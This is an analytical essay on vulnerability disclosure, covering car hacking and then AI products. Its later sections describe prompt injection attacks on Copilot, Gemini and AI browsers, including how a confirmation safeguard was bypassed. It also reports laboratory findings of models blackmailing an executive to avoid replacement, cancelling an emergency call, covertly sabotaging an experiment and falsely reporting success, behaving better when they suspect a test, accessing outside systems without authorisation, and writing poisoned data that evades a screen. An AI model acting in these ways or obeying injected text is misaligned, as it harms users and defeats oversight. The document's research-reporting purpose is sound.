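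These figures show that a 90-day deadline is usually achievable for software, but they are weak evidence that the deadline makes repairs faster. Project Zero had no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Repairs also got faster while the basic limit stayed at 90 days, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement. In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing the affected company and product within about a week of each report. One aim was to warn other companies that build on the same code, because they often take a long time to pass a finished fix on to users.

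That gap is much wider for physical products. A software company can often test a patch and send it to every user over the internet. A carmaker may need its supplier to write the patch, hospitals may have to wait for the FDA to review one, and a faulty pacemaker update can injure the patient. So disclosure may speed up repairs less for cars and implants than for browsers. But it could also matter more for cars and implants, because their regulators can respond to publicity by requiring a recall, which software companies seldom face.

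Patch dates are also a poor measure of disclosure's effect in the Jeep case. The approaching conference talk had probably set the update's release date, and most owners had not yet installed the update when the flaw was publicly disclosed. A study of patch dates would miss both facts and record the Jeep as repaired five days before the disclosure, with no delay for disclosure to shorten.

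## Patching one exploit or redesigning the system

A patch can block one exploit and leave the underlying design unchanged. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler and its carrier, Sprint, closed the port that Miller and Valasek had used to hack a Jeep from miles away. But the steering still responded to false messages, and a year later the pair turned the same Jeep's steering wheel at high speed, this time using a laptop plugged into the car. Since then researchers have found new routes to other cars' steering, engines and door locks, and European law has begun to require security checks before a car goes on sale.

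### How deep does a fix go?

One simple way to judge a fix is to check whether an attacker could still cause the same harm through a different entry point. If so, the fix is narrow. This test matters because an attacker needs only one way to compromise a system, while a defender has to protect against all of them. UC San Diego's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms* attributes this point to Yoshi Kohno, a University of Washington professor who had worked on car hacking with Stefan Savage and who made it after the Jeep recall.

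A researcher can run this test without finding a second way in, by connecting directly to the car's wiring and seeing what an intruder could do from there. The result shows what the design allows after a break-in, but not how likely a break-in is.

The table applies the test to the Jeep's steering. Only the top row describes what Sprint did. The others are possible deeper fixes.

| Fix | What it would stop | What could still reach the steering |
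|---|---|---|
| Block the open mobile port | Long-range attacks through that port | Another flaw in the radio |
| Check new software before the radio's gateway chip accepts it | Attacks that rewrite the chip from the radio | A device plugged into the diagnostic port |
| Check the sender of every message | False messages from a plugged-in device | Control of a computer that is allowed to steer |

No row is perfect, so "architectural" is a matter of degree, but the middle row would have made a large difference. Miller, one of the two Jeep researchers, writes in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019) that the gateway accepted his replacement software without checking it. If it had checked, he doubts that he and Valasek would have gone further than showing that they could take over the radio.

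### Why the network trusts every message

Bosch released the CAN bus in 1986 to simplify the wiring between a car's computers, which then had no connection to the outside world. According to *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), each message starts with a number that identifies its type and sets its priority. If two computers transmit at once, the message with the lower number goes first. Normally only one computer sends each type of message, but nothing in the message proves which one sent it.

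The designers planned for faults by requiring a computer that makes too many transmission errors to stop transmitting, so that a broken one can't block the others. But an attacker who can cause errors may be able to use this rule to stop a working computer from transmitting.

Adding proof of origin is difficult. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) explains that digital certificates could identify each sender with certainty, but checking one for every real-time message is too much work for the cheap processors that cars typically use. Secret keys shared among the computers need much less processing, but an attacker who takes over one computer can use its key to forge messages from the others that share it. Some manufacturers are adding authentication, but *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) finds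 that even cars with automated driving still rely mainly on CAN.

Carmakers also can't seal the network, because the law requires interfaces into it, which garages use to diagnose faults (Foster and Koscher, 2015).

Sprint's block operated in the phone network, outside the car, so it could not change any of this. FCA US told NHTSA that the block "removes the risk of any long-range, remote hacking". That was true of the known route but too broad a claim, since security testing during NHTSA's inquiry found further flaws. Trend Micro's *A Vulnerability In Modern Automotive Standards and How We Exploited It* draws the same distinction between a remote flaw, which a company can patch, and a flaw in the network standard itself, which is "fundamentally hard to solve".

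### The same Jeep a year later

In 2015 the Jeep's safety checks let Miller and Valasek steer it only at low speed. Some systems also shut down when false messages conflicted with real ones. *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks* (2016), Black Hat's summary of their follow-up talk, acknowledges that safety-critical systems often resist this kind of manipulation.

Miller and Valasek presented a way around the checks in August 2016. According to Threatpost's *Miller, Valasek Deliver Final Car Hacking Talk*, they disabled a computer that sent genuine messages, then faked the car's speed and engine readings so that the steering would enter a test mode while the car was moving. They could then turn the wheel at any speed. They could also lock the parking brake on. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) describes a video in which one turn sent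 the Jeep into a ditch beside a cornfield.

In a reply reproduced in Techaeris' *If car hacking is in our future, it could be very bad* (2016), Fiat Chrysler said the attack required a computer inside the car and prolonged physical access. The company said the researchers had not found a new way to attack the car remotely and that someone appeared to have reinstalled older software on the Jeep. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) was just as dismissive, quoting a security writer who called the attack "sort of a non-threat".

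This was a fair judgement of the danger to Jeep owners that summer, but it is a much weaker objection to the demonstration as a test of the fix, because plugging in a laptop was a way to find out what the next remote intruder could do. The researchers said that someone who had found the 2015 flaw and kept it secret could have used the new attacks remotely. Fiat Chrysler maintained that its fixes ruled out a remote version, which the researchers disputed. The older software matters to that dispute because the recall had updated the radio, but it should matter much less to messages sent through the diagnostic port.

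Criminals also attack the network physically. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication* describes thieves who connect a device to a car's CAN bus, unlock the doors and start the engine. They aim to steal the car rather than control its steering, but they exploit the same misplaced trust in messages on the bus.

### New routes, 2024 to 2026

The Hungarian company PCAutomotive demonstrated a remote attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf at a conference in 2025. newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025) reports that the team got in through the entertainment system's Bluetooth connection and then moved through the internal networks. EVMagz says the team could turn the steering wheel while the car was moving, and that PCAutomotive dealt with Nissan and its suppliers from August 2023 to September 2024. The attack needed some action by the user (TechSpot's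 *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely*), so it was less powerful than the original Jeep hack. It shows that, five years after the Jeep recall, a manufacturer was still selling a car whose entertainment system offered a path to the steering. It doesn't show whether Fiat Chrysler's fix held, because the Leaf is another company's car.

Attacks can also start even further from the car. Also in 2025, the security company Kaspersky presented an audit of an unnamed carmaker. Kaspersky's team had used a flaw in a contractor's web application to get into the system that communicates with all the carmaker's connected cars. IT-Online reports that an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while someone was driving.

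Most of the web flaws gave less control over driving. In November 2024 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah took over an employee's account on a Subaru staff website. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that they could unlock, start or locate connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of each car's movements. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it. By the entry-point test this was still a narrow fix, because Subaru gives its employees such broad access that anyone who finds another way into a staff account could use it for theft or stalking.

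Similar flaws keep appearing. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker’s Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* describes one in a platform used by more than 1,000 American dealerships. In early 2026, two researchers found that they could unlock and start any connected car from two manufacturers, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. This was possible partly because the software contained administrator passwords that users could see.

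Equipment that the carmaker didn't install can give thieves another way in. UC San Diego researchers found that thieves could use Bluetooth to unlock about two million cars through alarms fitted by dealers. UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* says the team told one alarm company, KARR, in January 2025. KARR took some early steps but released its firmware update only on 20 July 2026, 18 months later and 20 days before the researchers' conference talk. Fiat Chrysler had also taken 18 months and released its update about three weeks before a talk. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea that the date of a talk can affect when a company releases a fix.

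*Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports on a Swedish study of 413 car software flaws published from January 2022 to September 2024. External applications accounted for 36.2% of them, a larger share than in earlier research. Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* describes this as a move from the car's own systems to apps and cloud services. The increase doesn't mean that the car's own systems have become safer, since it may reflect researchers looking at apps more often. Only 17 car-related flaws from the period were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers had used, and the study can't show what share of cars someone could hack.

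### What the newer rules require

The main binding rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate showing that it has a system for managing security risks from a model's design until the last car leaves the road. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer also needs approval for each type of vehicle from an authority, which checks its documents and tests a sample of the protections. The manufacturer must report on attacks and defences at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw its approval.

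R155 has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since 7 July 2024 and new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, but they must show that they manage the risks from their suppliers, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. This requirement is meant to catch risks like the contractor's flawed web application that Kaspersky found.

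An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers have to consider. One is "superfluous internet ports left open", which describes the Jeep's flaw well. Under the annex, the car "shall verify" the authenticity of messages from outside and of diagnostic commands, but measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network only "should be considered". So the rule is stricter about access from outside than about the internal network, where messages are trusted. Manufacturers must still protect a vehicle against the risks in their own assessments, which gives an authority some room to demand more.

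The rules are less strict for older designs. If a manufacturer first obtained approval for a type of car before July 2024, it can substitute another protection where a listed one is technically impossible, including when it extends the approval. This avoids forcing a redesign halfway through a model's life, but it also lets weaker designs stay on sale.

The 2021 engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to assess and manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life without prescribing a particular technology. Many companies use it to meet R155. It has no legal force by itself, a weakness it shares with several other industry standards, as Highways News' *Connected cars’ security issues highlighted in new report* notes. A carmaker can make it binding on a supplier by contract.

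In the United States, NHTSA recommends layers of protection, but its cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency has no equivalent of the FDA's power under section 524B to reject new devices.

There is little evidence on whether R155 has made cars safer. Manufacturers' technical files are confidential, and Miller complained in 2019 that nobody outside the industry could find out which companies had added basic protections. Injury counts can't measure the rule's effect either, because there were no known injuries to reduce. In a paper written after the Jeep hack, NHTSA said it knew of no real-world safety incident caused by car hacking. The Swedish data end less than three months after R155 began to cover all new EU vehicles. The passwords exposed in early 2026 do show that the industry still makes elementary mistakes.

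### Is a narrow fix good enough?

Patching one exploit is often enough, at least for a while. Sprint's block on the port was quick and cheap, and anyone could test it by trying to connect. Miller and Valasek knew the Jeep better than almost anyone outside the company, and they presented no new way to break in remotely the following year. That is modest evidence that the fix worked, though they had concentrated on the Jeep's internal network.

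Redesign also brings risks. Carmakers are replacing parts of their older networks with Ethernet, the technology used in offices. SecurityBrief UK reports that Ethernet was the way in for 25% of the vehicle vulnerabilities that one security company tracked over three months. Serag and colleagues conclude that CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests, and that its successors share most of the causes of its problems. Merely replacing CAN would therefore carry many of those problems into the new network. Even with proof of origin, an attacker could still flood the network with messages, and the review found that attacks on availability have the fewest effective defences.

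The main argument against stopping at a narrow fix is that it can end public pressure too early. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2016 because the remote danger appeared to be gone. Seven months later the researchers showed that the steering was more vulnerable than they had first thought, but there was no second recall. The earlier fix probably contributed, since it let Fiat Chrysler describe the problem as solved. However, the new attack required a laptop in the car, which may explain the lack of a recall just as much. Pressure also continued elsewhere, as shown by R155, whose original text dates from 2020.

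### What has led to redesign

Tesla made a deeper change after a single demonstration. In 2016, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, got from a Model S's entertainment system to its internal network by rewriting the software on a gateway that did not check it. Miller writes that Tesla then made the gateway accept only signed code. Signing was an established technique, and Tesla could send updates over the air, so the change cost little compared with replacing the network in every car.

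Low cost helped in other industries too. Large websites adopted HTTPS after Google showed that it needed little extra processing power, and election officials who gave up touchscreens could return to paper ballots. Both changes used existing technology. Authenticating every message in a car is more expensive, and it is still not universal after 15 years of repeated demonstrations.

Changes that need new hardware have to wait for replacement cycles. In 2016, Miller and Valasek expected that manufacturers would need years to re-engineer their systems. A rule that applies when a new model enters the market can reach manufacturers when redesign costs least. R155 is therefore better suited to architectural fixes than a recall. For the internal network, however, it still leaves the most expensive step largely to the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

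## Demonstrated attacks on AI products and what their makers fixed

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. Since 2025, outside researchers have used it to extract private files from Microsoft's Copilot, open an apartment's windows through Google's Gemini, and make AI web browsers give away one-time passwords. Microsoft and Google patched their products on their own servers, so users had nothing to install. But researchers later found other ways to get similar results from both companies' products, because nobody has a complete fix for the underlying weakness.

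### Why a language model obeys text it was only asked to read

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. That text usually includes the developer's rules, the user's request and any document the user asked about, and the model receives it as one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary between these parts. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score CVs. If a candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve it, the system may do so.

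Older websites had a flaw that looks similar, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command on the site's database. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can mark outside text, screen it for attacks, or train the model to give priority to its user, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. A car's internal network has a similar weakness, because the brakes accept a message without proof of which computer sent it.

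The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That year, Perez and Ribeiro described two forms of the attack, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). One made a model do the attacker's task, and the other made it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly. They used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot ignore its rules. The makers of AI assistants therefore had about two years of public warning before the cases below.

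### The email that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a worker's emails and files to answer questions. Aim Security, a start-up, studied it for about three months and in January 2025 reported a flaw called EchoLeak to Microsoft. An attacker could send an employee a single email, and when the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would pass confidential information to the attacker, even if the employee had never opened the email. The attack got past Microsoft's existing prompt injection filter and restrictions on links.

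*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said the whole process took five months, which he considered very slow. He said it took that long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of flaw. Aim published its findings on 11 June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft issued an advisory the same day, rating the flaw critical. Aim's private demonstration very probably prompted the fix, since the publicity came only afterwards.

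Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, where "real-world" means only that the product was on sale. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation.

Some of Microsoft's reported changes were narrow, such as removing certain links and images from outside content. A more fundamental change reportedly let organisations limit Copilot's use of outside messages. Gruss said a lasting fix would need a redesign, because AI agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process". His company sells protection against such attacks, but later events support his view.

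In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw that could make Copilot's enterprise search leak emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical too. The attack relied on a click rather than an email for Copilot to read, so the EchoLeak repair may still stop the original attack. But SearchLeak allowed much the same harm through a different entry point, which suggests that the repair was narrow. Varonis had already used part of the technique against the consumer version of Copilot, and Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, writes that the team was surprised that it worked in the enterprise version.

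### The invitation that opened the windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an attacker who knew only a person's email address could take control of Gemini by sending a calendar invitation. When the user later asked about upcoming events, Gemini could open the apartment's windows, turn on the boiler or operate the lights. In other demonstrations, the researchers streamed video of the user and copied the subject lines of emails. They attacked only their own accounts and homes. They wrote that they hoped to change the industry's view of AI security as the 2015 Jeep hack had changed its view of connected cars.

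They told Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days. By 26 June it had made Gemini require confirmation before sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and improved its filter for hidden instructions. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on a product in use. In a longer statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair reproduce on the study's website, Google mentioned "accelerating mitigations already in progress". So Google, like Fiat Chrysler, was already working on a repair, and the demonstration probably did more to speed it up than to prompt it.

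The confirmation step was the most fundamental of the three changes because it applied to an action regardless of what text had prompted it. Yair then found a way around it. On 17 August 2025, he reported that a hostile notification from an app such as WhatsApp or Slack could again make Gemini open windows. Gemini treated the user's "yes" to a harmless-sounding question as consent to the hidden action. The new attack could also plant a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar attack had not done, according to The Hacker News (2026).

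Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days after the report, that better filters had stopped the attack. There is no evidence that criminals used it. The first repair had blocked Yair's simpler attempts but had not removed the class of flaw. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that his employer, SafeBreach, urged companies to go beyond "localized mitigations". SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that in January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed another flaw involving calendar invitations, which could make Gemini leak a user's private meetings, and that Google confirmed and addressed it.

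### AI browsers

An AI browser can read web pages and act for its user on sites where the user is logged in. Ordinary browsers follow the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading another's content. An AI agent that works across every open site can break this separation by carrying information from one to another. The University of Washington reports that its researchers studied seven AI browsers, found that four gave attackers a way around the policy, and successfully attacked one. The team's paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, states that an attacker would first need a successful prompt injection.

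Brave, which makes a rival browser, told Perplexity on 25 July 2025 that web pages could take over its Comet browser. In tests, Comet sent a user's email address and one-time password to an attacker. Perplexity deployed a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day, according to a timeline reproduced by Swipe Insight. When Brave published its findings in August, it said the problem was still not fully solved (The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser*). Brave found more flaws in October. PPC Land reports that Perplexity allegedly dismissed other researchers' findings about Comet as "not applicable".

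| Product and route | Maker told | Maker's fix | Another attack on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, email | January 2025 | May 2025 | Through a link, disclosed June 2026 |
| Gemini, calendar | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | Through notifications, reported August 2025 |
| Gemini, notifications | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | Through the calendar, disclosed January 2026 |
| Comet, web pages | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025, incomplete | Through screenshots, October 2025 |

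Brave's work may have influenced other companies. One of its researchers writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Even so, the security company Zenity Labs took over Atlas in a demonstration at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, along with Comet, Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Callahan reports that some of the makers declined to patch their products.

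Other teams had similar trouble getting repairs. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak data, and that most of the makers had not fixed the problem when the results came out. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, does not name the products the company attacked because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure. Users of those products could not learn from the article that they were at risk, like owners of GM's Impala before 2015.

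### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He tells organisations to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if they cannot accept the remaining risk. Microsoft and Google have been less explicit, but after these attacks they described layers of defence and continuing work, not a cure. Gruss was more hopeful and pointed to research on models that can distinguish instructions from data.

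The NCSC's main advice is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what the model can then do. David C likes a rule from an online discussion under which a model that reads something from a person drops to that person's permissions. An assistant reading a stranger's email could summarise it but could not open a window, because the stranger has no right to. This would be an architectural fix because it would work whichever route the attacker used. But it would also stop the assistant from doing many useful things with a stranger's message, such as accepting an invitation and unlocking the door for the guest. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record.

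Less drastic designs split the work between two models. Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Exposes Vulnerabilities in Agentic Browsers, Compares to Cross-Site Scripting* (2026) describes a version in which a model with access to tools plans the task from the user's request, and a second model with no tools reads the outside material. Google's CaMeL system also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether it may go to a particular recipient. This kind of check could have stopped Copilot from sending company files to a stranger even after the email had manipulated it, but it could not keep a false price planted in an email out of a summary.

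### How often the attacks work

Recent models resist simple attacks well. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried 140 hand-written, multi-step attacks on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none worked. Given the sample size, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as about 2%.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker's goal is close to what the user asked for. Someone who asks for the cheapest hotel might get a different hotel, which is harder to notice than a demand for passwords. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared goals close to the user's task with unrelated ones on six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. At most 2.2% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt when the goal was unrelated to the task. When the goal was a wrong answer close to the task, 3.4% to 17% succeeded on the first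 attempt and 7.5% to 43.4% within three attempts. Rates were lower when the close goal was harmful rather than just incorrect.

Attackers can also learn from their failures. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter blocked every attack from a fixed list, but attacks that adapted to it still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used groups of AI agents that shared notes while searching for attacks, and concluded that more capable models might remain vulnerable to such methods.

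The highest recent success rates come from *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which found that 82% to 91% of indirect injections succeeded in simulated robot-control tasks, including on GPT-6-Astra. No model refused or asked for confirmation. The percentages match 9 or 10 successes out of 11, so the test was probably small. Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and each additional email costs almost nothing to send.

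### A repair that never finishes

AI companies can act faster than most of the makers in the earlier cases could. Each product usually has a known name and one responsible company, which can change it for everyone from its own servers, as Facebook did when it added encryption. This helps explain why Google dealt with Yair's second attack in 89 days, while Medtronic took almost eight years to recall its insulin pumps.

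The biggest difference from the Jeep case is that prompt injection has no complete fix. Fiat Chrysler could close the Jeep's open port and count how many radios had been updated, but Google can only make future injections less likely to work.

It is also unclear whether a company has a legal duty to fix such a flaw. Microsoft and Google acted without any reported order from a regulator, and the browser makers that declined to patch do not seem to have received one either. Outside testers, who have only patchy legal protection, therefore depend on the company's goodwill or on publicity to get flaws repaired. A duty modelled on car recalls would be hard to write, because a recall works only if a remedy exists. Lawmakers would have to decide how often attacks must succeed for an AI product to count as defective, or require a design that limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Requiring such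 a design looks more practical, since measured success rates vary so much with the test and the attacker's persistence.

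## Laboratory demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour and who can act on them

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from every developer it tested had sometimes acted against their employer in simulated offices, for example by blackmailing an executive who planned to replace them. The hazard came from the models' own behaviour, whereas in prompt injection an attacker misleads the model. Anthropic later changed its safety training. Officials reacted much more strongly after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company in July 2026. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, fifteen states demanded answers, and California sued in November.

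### The blackmail experiment

In the main scenario, a model overseeing a fictional company's email read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Anthropic tested 16 models. The published rates come from 100 runs per model, according to Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, a programmer's commentary on the study.

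The researchers varied the scenario to see what changed the models' behaviour. VentureBeat reports that models still resorted to blackmail when their replacement had the same goals, so a conflict of goals was not necessary. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In the most extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency call. Seven of the ten models in the published chart cancelled it in more than half their runs, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

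Anthropic called this last scenario "extremely contrived". It said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 despite the finding. It had noticed the behaviour while training the model, and it described the blackmail test in the system card, the safety report it published for the model.

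Later models were trained differently. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no examples of a model using tools. They think the model treated its instructions in the simulated office as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

To reduce the misbehaviour, Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the AI behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios and used one twenty-eighth as much text.

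Training on near-copies of the test was a narrow fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training also makes misbehaviour harder to detect, because the model passes the test without becoming much safer. They add that although Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the same tests, this does not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere.

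This is fairly direct evidence that a demonstration changed a product, since Anthropic's researchers say these failures led to the new training. But Anthropic is describing its own work, and the blackmail was only one of several problems it had found in Claude 4.

### Getting past a safety check

A more recent demonstration is closer to a conventional security test. AI companies screen training data for material that could teach a model bad behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would pass such a screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

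Claude was following instructions, so the result demonstrates a capability rather than a tendency. The researchers also call the game deliberately one-sided. The screen resembled those Anthropic uses in production, but the company has other defences and never deployed the resulting models.

The October 2026 report describes possible consequences more than actual ones. It says that the examples could help test and improve future screens, and that the researchers are applying the method to other safety questions. A developer could at least check whether an improved screen catches the same examples. That is a much clearer goal than making a model trustworthy in every office.

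### How far the comparison with a hacked car goes

Unlike the open port in the Jeep, a fault that engineers could find and close, the misbehaviour Anthropic measured was a tendency that changed with the wording of the scenario. In one test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

A rate of 96% is therefore weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in real offices. If one work session in ten million put an agent in the same position, that rate would mean 96 cases of blackmail in a billion sessions. But nobody knows how often such a position arises, and real agents usually have other options, such as raising an objection.

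Who stages the demonstration also matters. Anthropic was both the researcher and, for Claude, the developer, so it could start on a remedy without persuading a reluctant company. But a developer that tests its own models also decides which failures to publish.

Anthropic has no such control over its rivals' models, and for those it is an outside demonstrator, like Miller and Valasek. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) placed each of twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported success. The other eleven models interfered covertly only once in 220 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly.

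Google could reasonably object that a team that included Anthropic staff chose the scenario. Lynch and colleagues developed it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn readers not to rank the models by these rates. They note that Google has not published a standard for Gemini's behaviour comparable to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which makes it harder for outsiders to argue that the model broke its maker's own rules.

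Retraining is slow and its effects are uncertain, but a company can limit the damage in other ways. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the 2025 study, told VentureBeat that neither people nor software had monitored the agents' output in the experiments, and that such safeguards were still workable. A company could also require a person to approve every irreversible action, much as Google made Gemini ask before taking sensitive ones. This is the closest equivalent to Sprint's block on the Jeep's port.

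### Models that suspect a test

A language model, unlike a Jeep's brakes, may behave differently when it is being tested. In one version of the 2025 study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. Models may therefore behave better in tests than they would in use. The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment, because the model sorted the runs itself, and those it judged real may have differed in other ways.

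Other results do not follow this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. The model covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is no clear difference in rate. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

An AI's belief that it is only being tested can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and missed the fourth at first. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

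### Do contrived tests show anything?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the blackmail study "irresponsible". Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying that the researchers revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the scenario. He also said that, a year later, nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

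A more careful criticism came from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers also rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions and describe models too readily in human terms. They say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

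The 2025 study partly addresses the complaint about controls. For the server-room test, the researchers also ran a version in which the model had no reason to want the executive dead, and excluded models that cancelled more than 1% of the emergency calls in that version. But Anthropic conceded another of the sceptics' points, that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model used a detail because the story seemed to call for it.

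*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the prompts may have taken hundreds of attempts. It argues that the purpose was to find out whether the behaviour could occur and under what conditions, not how a model usually behaves. It also proposes measuring how long people need to produce the behaviour, which would roughly indicate how easily it might arise by accident.

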